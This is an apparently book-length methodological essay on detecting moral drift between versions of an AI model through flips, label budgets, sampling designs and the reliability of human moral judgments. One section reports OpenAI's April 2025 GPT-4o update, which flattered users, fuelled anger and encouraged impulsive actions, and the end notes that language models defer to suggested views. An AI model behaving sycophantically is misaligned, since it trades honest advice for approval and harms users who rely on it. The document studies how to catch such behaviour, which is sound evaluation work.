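Doubt appears only temporarily in this example. Between versions 9 and 13, the probability is between 0.56 and 0.44, so a rule that picks uncertain cases would select these. By version 21, the model is as confident that keeping the secret is wrong as version 1 was that it is fine, so the rule would miss these cases if the developer's few labels had gone to others during versions 9 to 13. Training that makes a model more decisive would shorten the period of doubt.

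A frozen version also helps with cases that didn't exist when the drift began. In the earlier example of the son and his mother's diagnosis, versions 5 and 6 agreed on the new cases because both had inherited version 4's crude rule. Version 3 didn't have that rule, so if the developer runs version 3 on those cases, its answers will probably differ from version 6's and the cases will show up as flips.

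Comparing the model with an early version also has drawbacks. The list of differences gets longer with every round and includes old improvements as well as errors, so the developer has to record which cases people have already judged and set them aside. Someone has to choose which version to freeze, and any error in that version won't show up as a difference as long as later versions repeat it. Keeping two frozen copies, one from the start and one from a few rounds ago, would make it easier to tell when a change happened.

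### A change that the usual checks missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's later and longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), goes through the checks one by one.

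The new model generally looked good on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those that examine behaviour, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honest advice. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and released the update.

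The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Approving each change separately has the same weakness as comparing only neighbouring versions, since a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable one.

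OpenAI's account doesn't report how often the old and new models gave different advice on the same personal problem, so we can't tell whether a flip score would have caught the change. It probably would have, since the change quickly became obvious in use, but only if the pool had included requests for advice about people's own lives. OpenAI says such use was not a primary focus at the time.

The trial with users also shows that it matters whose judgments are collected. The people rating the answers were often the ones the model was flattering, and their approval counted in favour of the release. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing by its own staff.

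## How many human judgments each design needs

Once a developer has a list of flips, few of which are noise, people must judge whether the changes were improvements. The developer needs few judgments to learn which of two versions is better, but many more to learn how often the better one is wrong.

### Why agreed cases can't separate two versions

As noted earlier, exactly one of two versions is right on a flip, so flips account for the whole change in the error rate. Let f be the share of the pool that flipped, p the share of flips on which people side with the old version, and s the share of the pool on which both versions are wrong. Then

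old error = s + f(1 − p)

new error = s + fp

and subtracting one from the other leaves

new error − old error = f(2p − 1)

The shared errors s cancel out, and the developer can find f by running both versions, so p is the only unknown. If p is above one half, the new version is worse. Only labels on flips give information about p, so labeling even every agreed case in the pool would not show which version is better.

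If the model can also answer "it depends", both versions may be wrong on a flip. The difference then becomes f(p − r), where r is the share of flips on which people side with the new version. Cases on which the two versions agree still cancel out.

Cases where two versions give the same verdict cancel out when a developer compares only verdicts, but they no longer do if the developer also cares how sure each version is. Suppose a service lets the model answer when it is most confident and passes other cases to a person. Versions 3 and 4 both say that a father may read his daughter's messages and that a customer may keep an overpayment, but version 3 is surer about the messages and version 4 about the overpayment. If people accept the first verdict and reject the second, version 3 is the better choice, because it is less sure of the rejected verdict and would pass that case to a person sooner.

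Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons among small classifiers on nine datasets, such as spam and breast cancer records. The classifiers disagreed on about 21% of cases. Labels on those cases were enough to identify the most accurate classifier in all 108 comparisons, but not in any comparison to identify the best one on a measure that penalises confident errors more heavily. That took further labels on cases where the classifiers agreed, amounting to 41–42% of the pool. Kuboyama required certainty that no missing label could change the winner, so a developer who accepts some risk of error would need fewer labels.

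### 47 labels or 1,220

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 cases, the old and new versions of the model give different verdicts on 400. People side with the old version on 70% of these flips and reject the shared verdict on 5% of the other 9,600 cases.

| | Cases | Old version wrong | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, people side with the old version | 280 | 0 | 280 |
| Flips, people side with the new version | 120 | 120 | 0 |
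| Agreed cases, people reject the verdict | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Agreed cases, people accept the verdict | 9,120 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 (6%) | 760 (7.6%) |

The error rate has risen by 1.6 percentage points, which is 0.04 × (2 × 0.7 − 1).

The developer now wants a test that detects this rise. By convention, the test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). If the developer labels only flips, the test asks whether p differs from one half, and the standard formula gives

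n = [1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.7, this comes to about 47 labels.

If the developer draws cases at random from the whole pool instead, each label scores +1 when only the new version is wrong, −1 when only the old version is wrong, and 0 on an agreed case. The test asks whether the average score differs from zero. With Δ = f(2p − 1), the number of labels is

n = [1.96 · √f + 0.84 · √(f − Δ²)]² / Δ²

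or about 1,220. Roughly 1,170 of these labels fall on agreed cases and score zero. The other 50 or so fall on flips, so both tests rest on almost the same evidence. In general, a random sample needs about 1/f times as many labels, so the gap widens as successive versions become more alike.

The size of p matters even more than the choice between the two designs.

| Share of flips on which people side with the old version | Rise in error rate | Random labels | Labels on flips |
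|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 points | 4,900 | 194 |
| 70% | 1.6 points | 1,220 | 47 |
| 80% | 2.4 points | 540 | 20 |

These numbers are for sampling from an unlimited pool. Drawing without repeats from a pool of this size reduces the top row to about 3,300 and 130. The numbers also depend on one person's answer being enough to settle a case, and noisy answers would raise every number in the table.

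A developer who runs the test at 5% significance on 20 successive versions has a 64% chance of seeing at least one difference that isn't there. Testing at 1% significance cuts this chance to 18% and needs only 23 more labels on flips, 70 instead of 47.

Labeling 47 flips finds about 33 cases that the new version got wrong and the old one got right, but none of the 480 cases that both got wrong. Labeling 1,220 random cases finds about as many newly wrong cases and about 59 of the shared errors. Shared errors make up 63% of the new version's errors, so a developer who labels only flips will know that the model has become worse but not how often it is wrong.

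### Dividing 100 labels

Most developers will want answers to both questions. The next table shows how precise the estimates are with 100 labels in the same pool. Each figure is a standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, in percentage points. The true values are a rise of 1.6 points and an error rate of 7.6%.

| Where the 100 labels go | Estimated rise in error | Estimated error rate of the new version |
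|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole pool | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 flips | 0.4 | no estimate |
| 50 flips, 50 agreed cases | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 flips, 96 agreed cases | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 8 flips, 92 agreed cases | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The even split weakens the comparison only slightly, since a standard error of 0.5 is still small compared with a rise of 1.6. But it estimates the error rate less accurately than a plain random draw, because it uses 50 labels for 9,600 agreed cases.

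Suppose all 50 of those labels agree with the model. The developer might conclude that the agreed cases are fine. The highest error rate that would still produce 50 clean labels at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

so 50 clean labels are compatible with about 560 hidden errors, more than the 480 in the example. With a true rate of 5%, such a clean run happens about 8% of the time. A useful shortcut is that n clean labels rule out rates above roughly 3/n. To show that fewer than 1% of the agreed cases are wrong, the developer needs about 300 labels without a single error.

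The last two rows are stratified samples. The first gives each group labels in proportion to its size. The second uses the *Neyman allocation*, the split that estimates the error rate most accurately. It assigns labels in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of the human answers within it. People's answers vary more on flips, so flips get twice their proportional share. The improvement is tiny, from 2.32 to 2.28 points before rounding.

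### Sampling to compare models

Statisticians worked out the best way to choose cases for a comparison well before large language models. In 2012, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, considered a developer who has a baseline model and a challenger and can pay for a fixed number of labels. They derived the sampling rule that makes a test most likely to detect a real difference. When every case in the pool counts equally, the chance of drawing case x should be proportional to

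√E[(ℓ_new(x) − ℓ_old(x) − Δ)²]

where ℓ is 1 if a model is wrong and 0 if it is right, Δ is the overall difference in error rate, and E averages over the answers that people might give.

On a flip, the quantity in brackets is close to +1 or −1. On an agreed case, the two losses are equal and only Δ remains. In the invented pool, an agreed case therefore has about a sixtieth of a flip's chance of being sampled, but there are 24 times as many agreed cases, so they would still take about 28% of the labels. Those labels don't help determine which model is better. The method samples agreed cases to estimate how large the difference is across the whole pool. A developer who has run both versions on every case already knows how common flips are, and can skip the agreed cases.

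If the developer has no idea how people will answer, the rule picks at random among the flips. Sawade and colleagues tested the full rule and simplified versions on spam filtering, object recognition and two number-prediction tasks. The spam filters differed in how recent their training data was, which makes them a little like successive versions of one model. The full rule needed 70–90% fewer labels than random sampling to pick the better of two models equally often, and the simplified versions did almost as well.

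A developer who finds drift may have to choose among 20 saved versions instead of two. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, offer a method for this that needs only the models' verdicts and not their probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Give every model the same probability of being the best one.
2. For each unlabelled case, calculate how much a label is expected to reduce the uncertainty about which model is best.
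3. Ask for a label on the case with the largest expected reduction.
4. Raise the probability of the models that got the case right, lower that of the others, and return to step 2.

The size of the adjustment in step 4 depends on ε, the assumed error rate of the best model. At ε = 0.1, a correct answer multiplies a model's odds by nine relative to a model that got the case wrong. Okanovic and colleagues found that an adjustment this large can make the method settle on a winner too early, and that larger values of ε worked better. Across 18 collections totaling more than 1,500 classifiers, the method found the best model with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method, though typical savings will be smaller.

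The method sets ε without human labels by treating the models' most common predictions as correct. This is riskier when the models are versions of one model, because most versions may share the same error. The method also selects a model without estimating how often that model is wrong.

### Weighting for a fair error rate

If the developer knows each case's probability of being sampled, it can estimate the error rate without bias even when it samples some cases more often than others. An automated guess about each case can make the estimate less variable. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines the two methods.

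For case i, let yᵢ be 1 if people reject the model's verdict and 0 if they accept it. Let gᵢ be a guess at yᵢ, perhaps from another AI model or from the model's own doubt. The developer collects a label with probability πᵢ, and ξᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The estimated error rate is

ê = (1/N) · Σᵢ [gᵢ + (yᵢ − gᵢ) · ξᵢ/πᵢ]

Each case contributes its guess, and each labelled case also contributes a correction. Dividing by πᵢ is the inverse weighting described earlier, and it keeps the estimate unbiased however bad the guesses are. Bad guesses instead make the estimate less steady. On a fixed pool, its variance is

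Var(ê) = (1/N²) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − gᵢ)² · (1/πᵢ − 1)

With a fixed number of labels, this is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to the expected size of the gap between yᵢ and gᵢ. Nobody knows that gap in advance, so for questions with two possible answers, Zrnic and Candès use the predicting model's uncertainty instead, 2·min(q, 1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives to one of the answers. This is 1 for a 50–50 case and 0.06 for a case at 97%, so the confident case is about a seventeenth as likely to be labelled. On data from opinion research, the census and protein studies, they report needing, in the best case, over 80% fewer labels than a classical sample.

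Moral drift could make the estimate much more variable. If the model is confidently wrong about a group of cases, people label few of them, and each label gets a large weight. If each case in that group has a 2% chance of selection, every error people find adds about half a percentage point to the estimated error rate of a 10,000-case pool.

Researchers have tried to make the method more robust. *Active Testing* (2021) found that a separate model can be crucial for predicting where errors lie. Its approach beat an older one that relied only on the model under test, though the advantage shrinks as the pool grows. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, say that active inference can be brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy. Their method learns from data how the chance of labeling an item should depend on its score,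 without assuming the two are proportional.

They also adapt the sampling to the quantity the developer wants to measure. In one test, they used chest X-rays and an AI model's predictions to compare how common enlarged hearts are in patients above and below 40. Their method was about as accurate as a random sample with nearly three times as many labels. A developer might want to compare a model's error rates on family matters and on money, and the labels that best measure the overall error rate may not be the best ones for that comparison.

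### When a cheap rater is worth using

An AI rater can supply the guesses, but running it costs something too. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. If the developer sends the same share of cases to people regardless of content, the best share is

√[(c_g/c_h) · m/(V − m)]

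Here c_g and c_h are the costs of a cheap rating and a human rating, m is the average squared gap between the two ratings, and V is the variance of the human ratings. If m is close to V or larger, the cheap rater isn't worth using and people should rate every case in the sample.

In the invented pool, people reject 7.6% of the new version's verdicts, so V is 0.076 × 0.924, or about 0.07. Suppose an AI rater costs a hundredth as much as a person and wrongly predicts people's reaction on 5% of cases. The formula gives a share of about 16%, and the developer saves about a fifth of the budget over using people alone. A rater that is wrong on 8% of cases is useless, because one that approved every verdict without reading it would be wrong on only 7.6%. When moral errors are rare, a cheap rater therefore has to be very accurate to help, and one that shares the model's blind spots is unlikely to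 be that accurate.

The developer can also vary the share by case, sending people more of the cases that the rater is likely to get wrong. The best probability of sending a case to a person is then proportional to the square root of the rater's expected squared error on that case, up to a threshold above which every case goes to a person. This helps only if the rater's errors are concentrated in cases that the developer can identify.

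Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both approaches. In one test, they estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in users' conversations. Varying the share by case reached a given accuracy with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would need. However, the expensive rater in this test was an AI model, and the settings came from earlier comparisons of other models. On questions that people had rated, varying the share by case did only slightly better than the best fixed share, because the cheap rater's uncertainty scores differed little between cases.

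Without earlier data, estimating m, V and the other settings took 200 expensive ratings. A developer who can afford only 200 human labels per version would use all of the first version's labels on this step. Successive versions may be similar enough to reuse the settings, but a drifting model's pattern of errors is changing.

### Simple stratified samples against adaptive ones

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026), Liu, Zou and colleagues tested how much these refinements add to a simple design that uses the same automatic scores. They used three datasets of human preferences between AI answers, with 648, 2,017 and 2,870 comparisons, and 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that people had checked against the cited evidence. Because people had already labelled every item, the researchers could hide the labels, let each method request some of them, and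 compare its estimate with the true average.

The simple design has four steps:

1. Score every item automatically.
2. Sort the items by score into ten groups.
3. Draw items at random from each group in proportion to its size, and have people label them.
4. Average the labels in each group, and weight the averages by the size of the groups.

The scores affect only the choice of items, and the final estimate uses only human labels. With a quarter of the pool labelled, sampling without score groups gave a higher mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than sampling with them. The error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for at least ten of the 19 question-answering systems. The advantage of using score groups disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in them.

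Liu and colleagues then added refinements one at a time. Correcting the estimate with the scores, as in the weighted formula above, had helped a great deal without score groups. With ten groups, sorting by score had already captured most of the useful information in the scores. Even the best possible correction of a standard linear type reduced the error by only a further 1.00–5.27%, and finding that correction requires knowing all the human labels. Corrections learned from the sampled labels gained almost nothing on the preference data.

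Giving more labels to groups where the scores suggested that human answers would vary had larger effects in both directions. It reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by half in the best case, and raised it by 72% in the worst. In that case, the automatic scorer gave near-certain scores to the answers in its top group, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five, but people had rejected 23% of those answers.

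Making the scorer's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20. A developer who samples by confidence should therefore probably treat the model as less confident than it appears.

The researchers also tried paying for a first batch of labels to learn where people's answers vary. When the final estimate pooled all the labels in each group, quotas learned this way did not beat quotas based on scores alone for any of the 19 systems. Averaging the two sets of quotas gave a lower error than the score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems, but for only one of eight set-ups on the preference data. It also meant that the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time.

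Finally, they tested two published methods that choose individual items: a version of Zrnic and Candès's active inference that can't exceed its label budget, and RobustASI, a later variant that uses a first batch of labels to guard against inaccurate uncertainty scores. For 18 of the 19 systems, RobustASI had a lower error than a matching method that chose items uniformly at random. But it had a lower error than the simple stratified design for only four systems, and active inference did for seven. The comparison with the stratified design is the relevant one, because the developer has the scores either way and can sort cases by them at no extra cost.

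A more accurate estimate for each system didn't always help to identify the best one. At 250 labels per system, the score-based quotas reduced the error for most systems, but they identified the best of the 19 in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. A developer choosing which version to keep should judge a design by how often it leads to the right choice.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the simple design, using five to ten groups, and adding refinements only when older human labels show that they help. With 100 labels, ten groups per category can be too many. In one dataset with four categories, this would make 40 groups, and 30 of them would get only two labels each.

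None of their data concerns moral questions. Proportional sampling is a sound default for estimating an error rate. For comparing two versions, it puts most of the labels on agreed cases, which don't help the comparison, and using the identity at the start reduces the number of labels needed far more than any refinement the study tested. One sensible plan is to label 50 to 70 flips for the comparison and use the remaining labels on a proportional sample of the agreed cases, sorted into a few groups by topic and confidence. Weighting the two parts by their true sizes then gives an error rate for the whole pool.

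### The price of a list of settled questions

A reference set needs most of its human judgments before the first test. Suppose the developer wants about 500 settled cases and requires two panels of 20 people for each. If 700 candidates go to the first panel and 550 go on to the second, building the list takes 25,000 judgments. Over 20 versions, that is 1,250 judgments per version, about the same as the random sample in the earlier example.

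After that, testing a version on the list takes no human judgments unless a verdict flips. If five verdicts flip and each goes back to 20 people, the developer needs another 100 judgments. If a fault affects 1% of settled cases like those on the list, a list of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one affected case. The longer the developer can keep using the list, the fewer human judgments it takes per version on average.

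The 47 labels on flips assume one judge each. If the developer wants five judges for every flip, because flips are likely to be among the harder cases, the comparison takes 235 judgments, which is still far fewer than 1,220.

### Costs other than labels

To find the flips in a pool of 10,000 cases, the developer has to run both versions on all of them, which takes 20,000 verdicts. A random sample of 1,220 cases needs only 2,440. Let c be the cost of one verdict as a fraction of the cost of a human label. The two designs cost the same when

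47 + 20,000c = 1,220 + 2,440c

which gives a c of about 1/15. Labelling flips is cheaper as long as a verdict costs less than a fifteenth of a human label. The null test adds four more runs through the pool, for a total of 60,000 verdicts, and lowers the threshold to about a fiftieth. A short answer from a language model will normally cost far less than that, but long step-by-step reasoning on every case could come closer.

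Automatic scores also cost money. If an AI rating costs a hundredth of a human label, rating the whole pool of 10,000 cases costs as much as 100 human labels. Liu and colleagues advise subtracting this cost before setting the human budget. Committees and frozen versions add computing costs.

Some designs also take longer. A developer can draw a random or proportional sample all at once and send it to many people in parallel. A method that uses a first batch of labels to decide which cases to label next needs a second round. A method that picks each case after the last answer comes in, such as Okanovic and colleagues', makes people wait between cases. If the model keeps revising itself in the meantime, its next version trains on verdicts that nobody has checked.

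Many methods that give each case its own chance of selection meet the budget only on average. RobustASI exceeded its nominal limit in about 48% of runs in Liu and colleagues' main tests on the question-answering systems. Stopping when the money runs out changes the inclusion probabilities, so the developer can no longer assume that the weighted estimate is unbiased. Fixed quotas set the number of labels before judging begins.

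## How far human answers to the hard cases can be trusted

The estimate of 47 labels assumes that one person's answer settles a case. That is nearly true of easy cases. But on hard cases, which active learning selects and which probably include many of the flips, people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own answers from a few days earlier.

### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by four or five features, such as the years of life the transplant would add or the number of dependents. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features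 shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

For each repeated pair, a person's *stability* is the share of times they chose the patient they picked more often. It ranges from 50% to 100%, where 100% means they chose the same patient every time. The researchers meant three of the pairs to be easy and three to divide people. The table gives the results of the larger of their two studies, which had 52 participants.

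| Repeated pair | Answers choosing the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Divisive pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Divisive pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Divisive pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Across both studies, four pairs divided people, and on these the participants departed from their own usual choice 10–14% of the time on average. The paper's summary gives the range as 10–18%. Only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

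Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials. On the divisive pairs, people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. The instability was better explained by close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and people's choices were less stable when the two patients' weighted totals were nearly equal. The researchers point out that these cases also reveal the most about where a person draws the line. Active learning therefore selects the cases where people's answers are least reliable.

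*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found much the same. Its 404 participants each completed at least three sessions and changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6–20% of the time, more often on pairs with more trade-offs. Both studies used laypeople with nothing at stake and only one kind of question, so the rates may differ for questions about family secrets or conduct at work.

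Some of this instability may come from how the researchers presented the pairs. Because they shuffled the positions, a person who habitually chose the left-hand patient would look unstable, and we can't tell that habit from real wavering in the figures. Other experiments isolate such effects. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When they described a programme as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but when they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% preferred it. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral scenarios swayed professional philosophers about as much as it swayed other people.

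If every judge reads a case in the same wording, the wording biases all their answers in the same direction, and collecting more labels won't correct that. A developer can write each case in two or three ways, give each judge one version at random, and shuffle the order of cases. The wording then adds noise but biases the result much less.

### What noisy answers cost

Call the *settled answer* to a case the one most people would give if the developer asked a great many of them. Let r be the chance that a single rater gives it, and let p be the share of flips on which it sides with the old version. The share of raw answers that side with the old version is then

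q = p · r + (1 − p)(1 − r)

In the pool with 400 flips, p is 0.7. If r is also 0.7, then q is 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58, so a 70/30 split looks like 58/42. The general rule is

2q − 1 = (2p − 1)(2r − 1)

Here the visible lead shrinks from 40 points to 16. The number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the lead, so the comparison takes about 300 labels instead of 47.

| Chance that one rater gives the settled answer | Visible split | Labels needed on flips |
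|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70/30 | 47 |
| 90% | 66/34 | 74 |
| 80% | 62/38 | 134 |
| 70% | 58/42 | 304 |
| 60% | 54/46 | 1,220 |

In the kidney study, a randomly chosen answer matched the majority 53–72% of the time on the divisive pairs and over 99% of the time on the easy ones. Assuming 70% is therefore realistic if nearly all the flips are hard, and pessimistic if many are easy. At 60%, the developer would need three times as many flips as the pool contains, and would have to assign several raters to each.

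Labelling flips still takes far fewer labels than labelling at random. With the same noise, a random sample would need labels for about 7,650 of the 10,000 cases in the pool.

Noise does a different kind of damage to an estimated error rate. If people truly reject 5% of the model's verdicts on agreed cases, but each rater slips 10% of the time, the raw answers will reject 14%. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The developer can undo the distortion with

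p = (q − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

but needs to know r. A rough way to find it is to have a second person judge a random subset. Two independent raters agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so 82% agreement implies that r is 0.9. This assumes that r is the same for every case, which the kidney study contradicts, so it works better within groups of similarly difficult cases.

### One rater on many cases, or several on a few

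Asking several people about each flip and taking the majority answer is a wasteful way for a developer to handle noise when comparing two versions.

| Raters per flip | Chance that the majority gives the settled answer | Flips needed | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 304 | 304 |
| 3 | 78% | 150 | 450 |
| 5 | 84% | 106 | 530 |

The comparison covers the whole group of flips, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answer to each one. Having a rater judge a new case provides another noisy answer and more information about the group, while adding a rater to an old case only makes that case's answer clearer.

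Training is different because each label teaches the model about a particular case. With 300 judgments, a developer can have one person judge each of 300 flips and get about 90 wrong labels, or have five people judge each of 60 flips and get about ten wrong majority labels. A developer with only a few dozen corrections to train on can't count on the correct ones to outweigh the wrong ones, and a wrong correction may undo an answer that the model had right.

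Collecting several ratings per case isn't always better, since a model that sees many similar cases can average out the errors in their labels. Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, trained classifiers on online comments. When they selected comments at random, they usually needed fewer labels if they added them one at a time across comments than if they collected every available label for each chosen comment. Using several raters makes the most sense for unusual cases, where the model has few similar cases to offset a labeling error.

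### Active learning with unreliable people

Active learning uses earlier answers to choose later questions, so noise and changes of mind also affect which questions it asks. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to test how much this matters.

Kidney allocation motivated the work, but the simulated agents judged abstract options with 3 to 15 numerical features. Each agent had a hidden weight for every feature and normally preferred the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers asked each agent 5 to 50 questions, fitted a linear rule to its answers, and checked how often the rule predicted its choices on 1,000 new pairs. They repeated each set-up with 50 agents.

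The researchers compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. The *boundary method* selects the pair closest to the fitted rule's dividing line, as the smallest-margin rule does. The *Bayesian method* uses the mutual information rule. Both beat random questions when the agent's preferences were stable, its answers were noiseless, and the linear rule was the right kind of model. They then removed these conditions one at a time.

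| What the agent did | Active against random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed its weights partway, with five features | The Bayesian method often recovered and moved ahead, in some set-ups within 10 to 20 questions |
| Changed its weights after 20 or 30 questions, with ten features | Both active methods often tied or lost |
| Followed if-then rules instead of weights | The Bayesian method was slightly ahead with many features; with few, both methods tied or lost |
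| Let the weight of one feature depend on another | Both could win if there were few such links |
| Used information hidden from the researchers | The advantage shrank as more features were missing |
| Made random errors in its final answers | The Bayesian method won even with large errors, the boundary method only with small ones |
| Drew slightly different weights for every question | Both tied at almost every level of noise |

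Active learning did most clearly worse than random questioning when an agent with many features changed its mind late. By then, its model of the agent was based on answers that no longer applied, and it kept choosing questions to refine that model. Choosing questions at random doesn't depend on past answers, so it recovered sooner.

Whether active learning suits real people depends partly on which row describes them. Their wavering on close calls resembles random error in the final answer, which the Bayesian method handled well. But Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and found signs that people's weights change. Models of the same person's different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 88% for models fitted to answers from a perfectly consistent rule. That was only somewhat higher than the roughly 74% agreement between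 models of two different people.

The simulation points to a risk but is a poor guide to its size. It estimated one agent's preferences from scratch using at most 50 questions, whereas a developer asks many people and starts with a model that already predicts most of their answers. Moral cases written as stories also have far more than ten relevant features, and in the simulation having more features favoured random questions.

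Keswani and colleagues called for studies in which people answer both actively chosen and random questions, but there seems to be no published study that compares the two this way for moral judgments. *Moral Change or Noise?* tested how stable people's answers are, not ways of choosing questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gave an adaptive questionnaire to real users, but tested the effect of noisy answers on simulated users. In that study, the 22 people who gave up on the questionnaire had answered about eight questions on average, so a method that needs 30 answers to be useful may lose many of its participants first.

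### When people go on disagreeing

Some disagreement remains however carefully the developer asks. If people are split on whether a father may read his withdrawn daughter's messages, any single label overstates their agreement. The developer can instead collect the spread of answers and train the model's probabilities to match it. If 55% of people answer "acceptable" and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.55, its uncertainty is correct.

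Baumler and colleagues built a selection rule on this idea, called Disagreement Aware Active Learning. The developer first has several people label a small random set of cases, and trains a second model on them to predict how much people will disagree about any new case. If h(x) is that prediction, measured as entropy, the score for case x is

G(x) = |H(p₄(x)) − h(x)|

The developer asks people about the cases where the model's uncertainty and people's predicted uncertainty differ most. In the messages case, the copies of version 4 averaged 0.52, so the model's entropy is almost 1 bit. If people are probably split as well, the score is near zero and the case doesn't need a human label. If 95% of people would probably give the same answer, the entropy of their answers (h) is 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.71 and the developer asks a person to label the case.

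In simulations on existing labels for hate speech and toxic comments, choosing cases by the model's uncertainty alone did better than random selection on whether a comment called for genocide, where raters mostly agreed, but worse on whether a comment was dehumanising, the most disputed question. The new rule did well on both. It needed about 566 labels on the dehumanising question to reach a similar accuracy to the best competitor, which needed 1,022. Across five tasks, it needed at least 24% fewer labels on average, though ordinary uncertainty selection needed slightly fewer on one toxicity dataset. About 100 cases with several labels each were enough to train the disagreement predictor.

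The rule's choices also changed during training. It started with cases where people were predicted to agree. On the toxicity data, about two-thirds of its later requests were for extra opinions on cases that already had a label, mostly ones where the model had become more confident than people were.

The rule would miss a confident reversal of a settled judgment, which is a serious gap for a developer watching for moral drift. In the earlier example of the carer and the patient's purse, version 4 gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.97, while 95% of people say the opposite. The two entropies are 0.19 and 0.29, so the score is only 0.10, because the rule compares how sure the model and people are, regardless of which answer they favour.

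The spread of answers to a case also depends on who gives them. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) added a step in which the developer picks a case and then picks who should judge it. One version chooses the person who has most often given the rarest label so far, another the person whose past cases were least like this one, and a third the person least similar to the other available raters. All three are meant to collect minority views that choosing raters at random would mostly miss.

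They tried this on 990 chatbot conversations in which 172 people had judged whether the replies were safe. The best version used 38% fewer labels than training on every available judgment and predicted the majority answer slightly better. It also predicted individual raters' answers better, including those of the tenth of raters whom the model predicted worst. Choosing raters at random saved almost as many labels, about 37%, but predicted the majority answer less well. On a set of tweets labelled for moral content by only 23 people, with about four labels per tweet, the saving nearly disappeared. The method needs a large and varied group of raters to choose from.

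A developer can use this to decide whom to ask about flips. If version 4 has changed its verdicts on the care of elderly parents, a panel made up mostly of people in their twenties may give steady answers that carers would dispute.

### Keeping the model's verdict out of sight

A fresh label is a useful check only if the model hasn't influenced it. In a kidney allocation experiment reported in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Conitzer and colleagues (2020) gave people feedback on their decisions, supposedly from an AI system. They found some evidence that the feedback changed people's judgments even when it was random. Feedback presented as coming from human experts had different effects.

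This sort of influence does more harm than random error because it can reverse the result. Suppose again that people side with the old version on 70% of flips, and that judges see the new version's verdict. If a fifth of them simply adopt it, the split becomes 56/44. If three in ten do, it becomes 49/51, and the worse version appears better. Random errors can shrink a lead, but they can reverse it only by chance in a small sample. When influence reverses it, a larger sample only makes the false result look more certain.

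Judges should see only the case, not the model's answer, its reasons or the fact that versions of the model disagree. The developer should mix these disputed cases with ordinary ones, because judges who know that every case is disputed may start looking for problems.

The same applies to judges who hear from each other. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) summarises decades of social psychology in which people accepted views close to their own, defended positions they had committed to and gave way to unanimous majorities, although a single ally helped them resist. In the paper's own tests on 78 moral dilemmas, eight language models also moved towards nearby views and gave more weight to a view when told it was their own earlier answer, so blind judging is still needed when AI judges replace people.

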